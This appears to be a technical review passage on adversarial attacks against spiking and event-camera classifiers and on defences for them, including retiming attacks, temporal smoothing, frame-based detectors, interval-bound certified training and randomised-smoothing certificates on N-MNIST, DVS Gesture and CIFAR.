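Temporal smoothing beats adversarial training in every column, though this isn't apparent from the success rates. Smoothing helps because it reduces how much the input changes when a spike moves. Without it, moving a spike to the next bin empties one cell and fills another, a total change of 2. Smoothing spreads the spike evenly over three bins, two of which it still covers after the move, so the total change is two thirds.

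These results are upper limits on robustness. Yu and colleagues don't describe computing the attack through the filters, and smoothing is a simple average that gradients pass through easily, so an attacker who knew about it could probably do better. But they also don't mention retraining the network on smoothed recordings, which might restore much of the clean accuracy. Nobody has yet tried combining smoothing with adversarial training.

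### Why integer grids hold up better

The undefended VGG has almost the same clean accuracy on both kinds of grid, but at a total shift of 8,000 its accuracy falls to 42.7% on integer grids and 1.4% on binary ones. The other two gesture networks show a similar gap. The gap exists even though attacks on integer grids have an advantage, since one move carries a cell's whole count and 4,000 moves can therefore shift many more than 4,000 events.

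Yu and colleagues offer two main reasons. On a binary grid, a cell with a single stray event counts as much as a cell with nine, and moving the contents of either cell flips two cells completely. On an integer grid, the stray event is a small change relative to the larger counts in other cells.

The other reason concerns normalisation. Most networks rescale the input to each layer by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\Delta X$ is the change to the grid and $W$ the layer's weights, the change $\Delta Z$ after rescaling satisfies

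$$\|\Delta Z\|_2 \le \frac{c\,\|W\|_1}{\sigma}\,\|\Delta X\|_2$$

for a constant $c$. Counts vary more than zeros and ones, so $\sigma$ is larger on an integer grid and the same change has less effect. If moving one event changes a neuron's input by 0.2, for instance, that is 0.4 standard deviations when $\sigma$ is 0.5 but only 0.1 when $\sigma$ is 2.

The argument is plausible but incomplete, because it compares changes of the same size. An attacker on an integer grid can choose a cell with four events, which changes the neuron's input by 0.8 and brings the effect back to 0.4 standard deviations. The formula also gives only an upper bound.

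Part of the gap arises because the attack fails to find adversarial examples that exist. On integer N-MNIST grids, the spiking VGG appeared unusually robust. An attack aimed at it alone fooled it on 46.3% of recordings with a jitter of one bin and on 11.2% with 300 moves. Yu and colleagues also optimised an attack jointly against six networks, three spiking and three ordinary. At the same budgets, this attack fooled the VGG on 99.8% and 97.6% of recordings, so the first attack had missed most of the adversarial examples.

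With the joint attack, the advantage of integer grids on N-MNIST disappears. At 300 moves, the attack fooled the three spiking networks on 93.4%, 89.3% and 86.3% of binary grids, and on 99.2%, 94.5% and 97.6% of integer grids. Most N-MNIST cells hold only one or two events, so the two kinds of grid are similar on that dataset. Gesture recordings have more events per cell, so integer grids may have a real advantage there, but nobody has run the joint attack on them. The adversarially trained networks are also spiking VGGs, and their robustness on integer grids should also be tested with the joint attack.

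### Shifts that leave every frame unchanged

The networks in these experiments receive events grouped into ten time bins, so shifting an event within its bin has no effect on them. Such shifts can affect a network with finer timing. In September 2026, Dipu and colleagues described an attack called Null that uses only these shifts, so that a program working with coarser frames can't detect them.

Each gesture is divided into 160 fine bins of about 40 milliseconds, grouped into 20 frames of eight bins. Null moves an event to another fine bin in the same frame, at the same pixel and polarity. The frame's count is the sum of its eight bins, so moving any number of events this way leaves it unchanged.

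To choose the moves, Null computes the gradient $G$ of the loss for every fine bin. Moving an event from bin $s$ to bin $s'$ should raise the loss by about

$$G_{s'} - G_s.$$

The attack carries out the most promising moves first, recomputes the gradient from time to time and stops once it has moved a set share of the events. The table shows its success rates on DVS Gesture when it may move up to 10% of the events. The GRU is an ordinary recurrent network, and neither it nor the transformer uses spikes. The middle column comes from a single training run.

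| Network with fine timing | Anywhere in the frame | At most one fine bin | Random moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional spiking network | 81.6% | 34.7% | 0.6% |
| Spiking SEW-ResNet | 34.1% | 17.3% | 0.8% |
| Transformer | 51.0% | 58.0% | 1.1% |
| GRU | 98.7% | 98.7% | 2.2% |

Random moves do almost nothing, so the damage comes from choosing which events to move. The GRU is by far the easiest target, so networks with leaky neurons aren't the only vulnerable ones. The success rates are lower limits. In the run with restricted shifts, the transformer was fooled more often when events could move by one bin than when they could move anywhere in the frame, so the search again missed solutions. Dipu and colleagues also tried a form of PGD restricted to the same moves. It fooled the convolutional spiking network on 84.5% of recordings with the same number of gradient computations, and on more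 when it ran for longer.

These attacks cannot change the output of a classifier that receives only the 20 frames, because its input is bit-for-bit identical before and after the attack. This is proven rather than inferred from tests, so a stronger search for attacks cannot overturn it.

Such a classifier discards the order of events within each frame, which covers roughly a third of a second. This didn't measurably reduce clean accuracy on DVS Gesture, where the frame-only classifier reached 93.8%, the transformer with fine timing 93.7%, and the GRU 85.5%. Accuracy could drop more on a task that depends on faster movements, and a classifier that waits for complete frames can't respond as quickly.

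The immunity also ends when events move into a different frame. The networks that Yu and colleagues attacked took only ten frames as input, and moving events between frames defeated them. Dipu and colleagues report that on CIFAR10-DVS, unrestricted retiming changed the frame-only classifier's answer on 28% to 44% of recordings, even though the attack was aimed at other networks. Coarse frames thus protect fully against small shifts in the middle of a frame but offer no guarantee once a shift crosses a boundary.

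### Hidden from one program, visible to another

Dipu and colleagues describe the stealth of a change as relative to an observer, which is any program that receives some version of the recording. If $A(X)$ is what the observer receives from recording $X$, an altered recording $X'$ is perfectly hidden from the observer when $A(X') = A(X)$. They measure how far an attack falls short of perfect stealth by dividing the total change in the frame counts by the number of events.

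The attack by Yu and colleagues succeeded on every recording when it was run on the convolutional spiking network and allowed to move about 10% of the events. The total change in the frame counts was 19.8% of the number of events. Moving an event across a frame boundary changes two counts by one each, so the maximum was about 20%, and nearly every move must have crossed a boundary. Events moved by 277 milliseconds on average, compared with 180 for Null.

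A visible change may still evade a detector. Dipu and colleagues trained a detector on clean recordings and set it to raise a false alarm on about 5% of them. The attack by Yu and colleagues fooled the network without triggering the detector on 98.6% of recordings, and Null did so on 79.9%. The attack by Yao and colleagues, which adds and removes many events, did so on 36.1%.

A more specific check, such as counting all the events in each time step, might do better. In *Temporal Poisoning*, Riaño, Picek and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor by applying a fixed time shift to the training recordings of one class, with the labels left correct, so that the same shift would later make the model predict that class. The shift preserves each pixel's event counts and vanishes when the events are summed over time, but they could detect it by counting events per time step. An attack tailored to each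 recording has no fixed pattern and may be harder to catch this way, particularly if it moves only a few per cent of the events.

Counting the same recording's events in additional, shifted frames further limits what an attacker can change. For one pixel and one frame, eight fine bins with a fixed sum leave seven counts free to change, or 87.5%. If the defender also counts events in frames that start two fine bins later, the two sets of boundaries cut each frame into pieces of two and six bins. An attack that leaves both sets of frame counts unchanged has to preserve the count in every piece, so six of the eight counts are free, or 75%. A third set of frames, starting four bins later, reduces this to five, or 62.5%.

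Dipu and colleagues reran Null under these constraints on one set of trained networks. Its success rate fell from 74.9% to 61.9% and then to 37.2% against the convolutional spiking network, and from 38.0% to 29.5% and then to 20.7% against SEW-ResNet. The GRU remained almost as easy to fool, which fits its failure when events could move by only one fine bin.

The attacker has to know which views the defender uses. Dipu and colleagues took recordings altered to leave the event counts in the original frames unchanged, then recounted the events in frames of random length. The counts differed from those of the clean recordings for about 97.5% of the random choices, but a defender wouldn't have the clean recordings to compare against. In a separate simulation with an artificial, regular disturbance, a detector that used the actual frame lengths almost always distinguished attacked signals from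 clean ones, while a detector that assumed the standard length did no better than chance.

The extra views only limit an attacker who wants to stay hidden to a smaller set of changes. An attacker who doesn't mind being noticed can ignore them, because the network itself is no more robust. Dipu and colleagues report no adversarial training against Null, so it is an open question whether a network with fine timing could learn to resist such small shifts while losing less clean accuracy than the networks that Yu and colleagues trained on larger shifts.

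## Training for a provable bound on neuromorphic MNIST

Nearly every robust accuracy reported so far is an upper limit, because a better attack could lower it. A proof that no change within the budget can alter the network's answer on a recording rules out every attack within that budget, including ones not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and that have such a proof. It is a lower limit on robust accuracy, because an input without a proof may still be safe. The true robust accuracy therefore lies between the certified accuracy and the accuracy under the best known attack.

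In 2022, Liang and colleagues adapted this approach to spiking networks and tested it on N-MNIST. They used the calculated bound as the training loss. The trained networks made far fewer errors under attack, but the bound isn't a full guarantee for event recordings.

### Passing intervals through a spiking neuron

Interval bound propagation (IBP) replaces each number in a network with a range. It starts from the range that each input cell may take and works out, layer by layer, the lowest and highest values that could result. The version for spiking neurons, S-IBP, keeps a lower bound $m^l$ and an upper bound $m^u$ on each membrane potential at each time step, and compares them with the threshold:

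- If both are below the threshold, the neuron can't spike.
- If both have reached it, the neuron must spike.
- If the threshold lies between them, the neuron is undecided, and S-IBP has to allow for either outcome.

An undecided input widens the range of every neuron it feeds. The input from the layer below lies between

$$\sum_j w_j s^l_j + \sum_{j\in U}\min(w_j,0) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_j w_j s^l_j + \sum_{j\in U}\max(w_j,0),$$

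where $s^l_j$ is 1 for inputs that must spike and 0 for the rest, and $U$ is the set of undecided inputs.

Suppose a neuron has a threshold of 1 and keeps half of its potential from one step to the next. It receives an input of 0.6 at each of two steps, and the attacker can add a spike worth 0.5 at the first step.

| | S-IBP range | What can really happen |
|---|---|---|
| Potential at step 1 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.6 or 1.1 |
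| Carried over to step 2 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.3 or 0 |
| Potential at step 2 | 0.6 to 1.1 | 0.9 or 0.6 |
| Total spikes | 0 to 2 | 0 or 1 |

The neuron can't spike at step 2, whatever the attacker does, but S-IBP leaves it undecided. Once the neuron is undecided at step 1, S-IBP bounds the remaining potential only between zero (after a reset) and the threshold. If the attacker's spike had been worth 0.1, the potential would have ranged from 0.6 to 0.7 at step 1 and from 0.9 to 0.95 at step 2, which proves that the neuron stays silent.

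The looseness then spreads to the next layer. If a neuron there has 100 undecided inputs, half with a weight of 0.1 and half with −0.1, the width of its range is ten times its threshold, so it will almost certainly be undecided too. Intervals are most likely to leave neurons undecided when they are near their thresholds, and Wang and colleagues used threshold guarding to reduce the number of such neurons.

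### What the linear bounds add

CROWN, another bounding method from ordinary networks, works backwards from the output and bounds it with linear functions of the input. Unlike plain intervals, these functions can keep track of two quantities that depend on each other. For decided neurons they are exact. For an undecided neuron whose threshold is nearer to $m^u$ than to $m^l$, the spiking version, S-CROWN, uses

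$$0 \le s \le \frac{m-m^l}{V_{\text{th}}-m^l}, \qquad (1-s)\,m^l \le z \le (1-s)\,V_{\text{th}},$$

where $m$ is the potential, $s$ the spike and $z$ the potential left after any reset. If the threshold is nearer to $m^l$, the upper bound on the spike is 1 and a sloping line bounds it from below.

The bounds on $z$ express the fact that a neuron that has just spiked has nothing left. In the example, they give $m_2 \le 0.6 + 0.5(1-s_1)$ for the potential at the second step, so $s_2 \le 1.25(1-s_1)$. Adding $s_1$ to both sides gives

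$$s_1+s_2 \le 1.25 - 0.25\,s_1 \le 1.25.$$

The true maximum is 1, and S-IBP allowed 2.

Training runs S-IBP forwards to get the ranges, then S-CROWN backwards to get a lower bound on the output, which serves as the loss. The perturbation budget grows from zero over 250 epochs, then stays fixed for 50 more. Using more time steps loosens the bounds and slows training. With one, three or five time steps, an epoch took 2.6, 7.7 or 12.9 times as long as an epoch of ordinary training. Liang and colleagues chose three, although their networks normally take ten. The resulting bound does not apply to a ten-step run, even with the same weights.

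### Results on three datasets

The team trained two kinds of network on N-MNIST, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing). The fully connected network has hidden layers of 512 and 256 neurons. The convolutional network has two convolutional layers, with 64 and 128 channels, and a hidden layer of 256 neurons.

For the two image datasets, the training budget is the width of the range for each pixel, so 0.12 lets a pixel vary by 0.06 in either direction. For N-MNIST, the budget is the share of cells that may flip. The table shows the strongest attack in each case, where "before" means ordinary training and "after" means training on the bound. Attack error is 100% minus robust accuracy, measured on 300 test inputs.

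| Dataset | Network | Training budget | Attack budget | Clean accuracy, before | Clean accuracy, after | Attack error, before | Attack error, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.005 | 0.0014 | 96.3% | 96.3% | 48.7% | 18.3% |
| N-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.005 | 0.0015 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 49.0% | 12.0% |
| MNIST | Fully connected | 0.12 | 0.154 | 99.7% | 95.0% | 50.0% | 24.3% |
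| MNIST | Convolutional | 0.12 | 0.190 | 99.7% | 96.0% | 50.7% | 13.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fully connected | 0.01 | 0.114 | 86.7% | 86.4% | 49.7% | 38.7% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Convolutional | 0.005 | 0.100 | 89.7% | 83.3% | 52.3% | 34.3% |

The headline result comes from the convolutional network on MNIST, where attack error falls by 37.7 points and clean accuracy by 3.7. The same design does almost as well on N-MNIST, with drops of 37 and 3 points. Sampling error on 300 test inputs is far too small to explain such large reductions in attack error.

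On Fashion-MNIST, which is harder, training on the bound raised the convolutional network's error under the weakest attack from 19.7% to 22.0%, mainly because its clean error rose from 10% to 18%. Liang and colleagues nevertheless write that the trained networks were harder to attack in every case.

The N-MNIST budget of 0.0015 lets the attack change only about 35 of the 23,120 cells in a ten-step recording, which is less than 1% of the number of events in an average recording. The total may differ somewhat because the team states the limit per iteration, as a fraction of the cells. SpikeFool typically needed about seven times as many changes on Büchel and colleagues' N-MNIST network, though with finer time bins.

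The team's own spike-compatible attack may also have been too weak. Training on the bound favours networks with fewer undecided neurons, and it can reduce their number by moving potentials away from the threshold. Part of the gain could therefore be gradient masking, as with threshold guarding. Nobody seems to have retested these N-MNIST networks with a better surrogate or with Lun and colleagues' sparse dynamic attack.

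### Which changes the bound covers

For event input, the training marks randomly chosen cells as changeable and computes the bound for that choice. On N-MNIST, it marks about 12 of the 2,312 cells in each time step, or 35 over three steps. If the bound proves that the answer can't change, the proof covers all $2^{35}$ ways of filling those cells, about 34 billion recordings.

But an attacker can choose different cells. There are more than $10^{112}$ ways to pick 35 cells out of 23,120, and a proof for one choice doesn't cover the others. Liang and colleagues say they can't guarantee robustness for a given number of flipped events. The N-MNIST gains are therefore measured by attacking the network, as they are for adversarial training.

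The search space is finite and a valid bound is possible in principle, although the team says the space can't be bounded. An attacker with $k$ flips can raise a first-layer neuron's input by at most the sum of the $k$ most harmful flips for that neuron. Using that sum as the upper bound would cover every choice of cells, but the bound would be much looser, because each neuron would get its own worst set of flips, while a real attacker has to use one set against all of them.

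The MNIST and Fashion-MNIST results have no guarantee either. These networks use random (Poisson) coding, and the bound assumes that the clean and altered images use the same random numbers. In use, the network draws new numbers, and almost any pattern of spikes could occur.

### Smoothing for rate-coded networks

Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and colleagues (2024), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks*, based a proof of robustness on this randomness. They run the network many times on the same image, with new random spikes each time, and take the most common answer, which is a form of randomised smoothing.

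With a single time step, brightening a pixel by 0.01 raises its chance of spiking by 0.01. This changes the spike in at most 1% of runs, so it can't shift the probability of any answer by more than 0.01. Changes to several pixels add up. If the leading class has probability $p$, the vote is therefore safe against any change $\delta$ with $\|\delta\|_1 < p - 0.5$. For $T$ time steps, Mukhoty and colleagues prove that it is safe if

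$$\|\delta\|_1 < \frac{p-0.5}{T\,3^{T-1}}.$$

They use four steps, so the divisor is 108. Even if $p$ were 1, the limit would be 0.0046, just enough to change one pixel in the image by one grey level out of 255.

The team estimates $p$ from 100 runs, with 99% confidence. Even if all 100 runs give the same answer, the team can conclude only that $p$ is at least 0.955, so an image reaches the largest reported radius, 0.45/108, only when every run agrees. On this test, certified accuracy was 37.0% on CIFAR-10 and 18.5% on CIFAR-100. Adversarial training raised the CIFAR-10 figure to 38.8%.

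Mukhoty and colleagues suspect that the divisor could be smaller, and they are right. A pixel's $T$ spikes are independent draws, so changing its brightness by $\delta$ alters at least one of them in at most a fraction $T\delta$ of runs. The divisor can therefore be $T$, which is 4 here, instead of 108. The same runs would then certify the same accuracies at radii 27 times larger, up to about 28 grey levels in one pixel.

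That is still small by the standards of ordinary networks. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) lists 69.8% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an L1 radius of 0.5 for an earlier smoothing method. The usual PGD budget of 8/255 per pixel allows a total L1 change of about 96, far beyond any of these certificates. Random coding also lowers clean accuracy. With ten runs per image, the rate-coded network scored 83.2% on CIFAR-10, against 92.2% with direct coding. In *Improving Generalization and Robustness in SNNs Through Signed Rate Encoding*, Mukhoty, AlQuabeh and Gu (2025) identify coding noise as a key reason for both the lower clean accuracy and the greater robustness.

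The certificate covers changes to pixel brightness before the random coding, so it doesn't apply to event recordings, which arrive as spikes. Flipping one cell of a binary grid is a change of 1, twice the largest radius the method could certify. A defender could add noise to the events, for instance by making occupied cells spike with probability 0.55 and empty ones with probability 0.45. Flipping a cell would then change its spike probability by only 0.1, and the single-step argument would cover four flips whenever $p$ was above 0.9. But the network would have to recognise the digit from nearly pure noise.

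### Certificates for added, deleted and moved events

No certificate published in 2025 or 2026 appears to cover inserted, deleted or retimed events at the budgets that attackers use against event-camera classifiers. Yu and colleagues list certification baselines among the safeguards against misuse of their retiming attack, but a certificate for a limited number of flipped cells wouldn't cover their jitter budget, which lets nearly every event move. *PAFS* (2026), a paper on robust event-based networks, still cites the 2024 smoothing result for certified analysis. *Input and Horizon Dependent Structural Fidelity in Chunk Coupled Spiking Networks* (2026) uses the same threshold test as S-IBP, but to prove that changes to a simulated network don't alter its spikes.

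Exact checks exist for very small budgets. Seong, Kim and Ko (2024), in *Towards Efficient Formal Verification of Spiking Neural Network*, describe an earlier method by Banerjee and colleagues that uses a constraint solver on the network's equations to check whether a limited number of flipped spikes can change the answer. When they tested it with one flip and only ten hidden neurons, the solver ran out of time on 13 of 14 Fashion-MNIST images, after more than 40 hours each.

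Seong and colleagues instead coded each pixel as a single spike, earlier for brighter pixels, and let the attacker shift spikes in time. They tried every permitted shift, which means about 1.2 million possibilities for a total shift of two steps on an MNIST image. For a network with 512 hidden neurons and 256 time steps, this search proved all 14 test images safe, in about half an hour each. The smallest total shift that Yu and colleagues allowed on N-MNIST was 500 bins, which gives too many combinations to try them all.

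In *Aggregate accuracy conceals concentrated temporal vulnerability in a spiking speech classifier*, Dikmen (2026) did the same for a larger network and real timing data, though from speech rather than a camera. Dikmen tested every possible move of one count by one 5-millisecond bin in 100 recordings of spoken commands, which took 725,070 runs. The network classified 84 of the recordings correctly, but 13 of these could be made to fail by a single move. Its robust accuracy against one move is therefore exactly 71% on this set. Covering two moves would take roughly 26 million runs per recording.

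With the full set of answers, Dikmen could also measure how much a gradient search misses. A search that ranked moves by surrogate gradient and tried 100 per recording found 7 of the 13 vulnerable recordings, slightly fewer than random choice would find on average. One recording had a single harmful move among 6,941, and the gradient ranked that move 781st.
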